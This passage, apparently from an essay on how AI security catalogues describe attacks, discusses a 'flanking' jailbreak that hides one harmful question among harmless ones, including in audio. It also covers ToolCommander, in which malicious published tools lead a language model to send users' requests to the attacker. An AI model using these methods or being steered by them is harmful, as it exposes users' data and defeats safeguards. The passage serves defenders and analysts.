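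| The attack hides one bad question among harmless ones | Testers can try the same arrangement in typed text as well as audio |
| Gemini judged its own answers | Analysts should give the 67 to 93 per cent range less weight |

A catalogue can include some of this without becoming much longer. Promptfoo's *Multimodal Flanking Jailbreak*, an entry for the same paper in another company's catalogue, states that the attack needs only black-box access, that no independent reproduction is documented, and that the severity hasn't been rated. Its field for tested models is empty even though the description mentions Gemini, but readers can at least see that the information is missing.

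Cisco could have described ToolCommander in fewer words and still told defenders more:

"An attacker who can publish tools on a lightly checked platform may trick a language model into sending users' requests to those tools. When the attacker had full access to the software that shortlists tools, the attack caught between 14 and 92 per cent of test requests. A filter for odd text may detect this version. Companies that use only tools they have checked themselves face much less risk."
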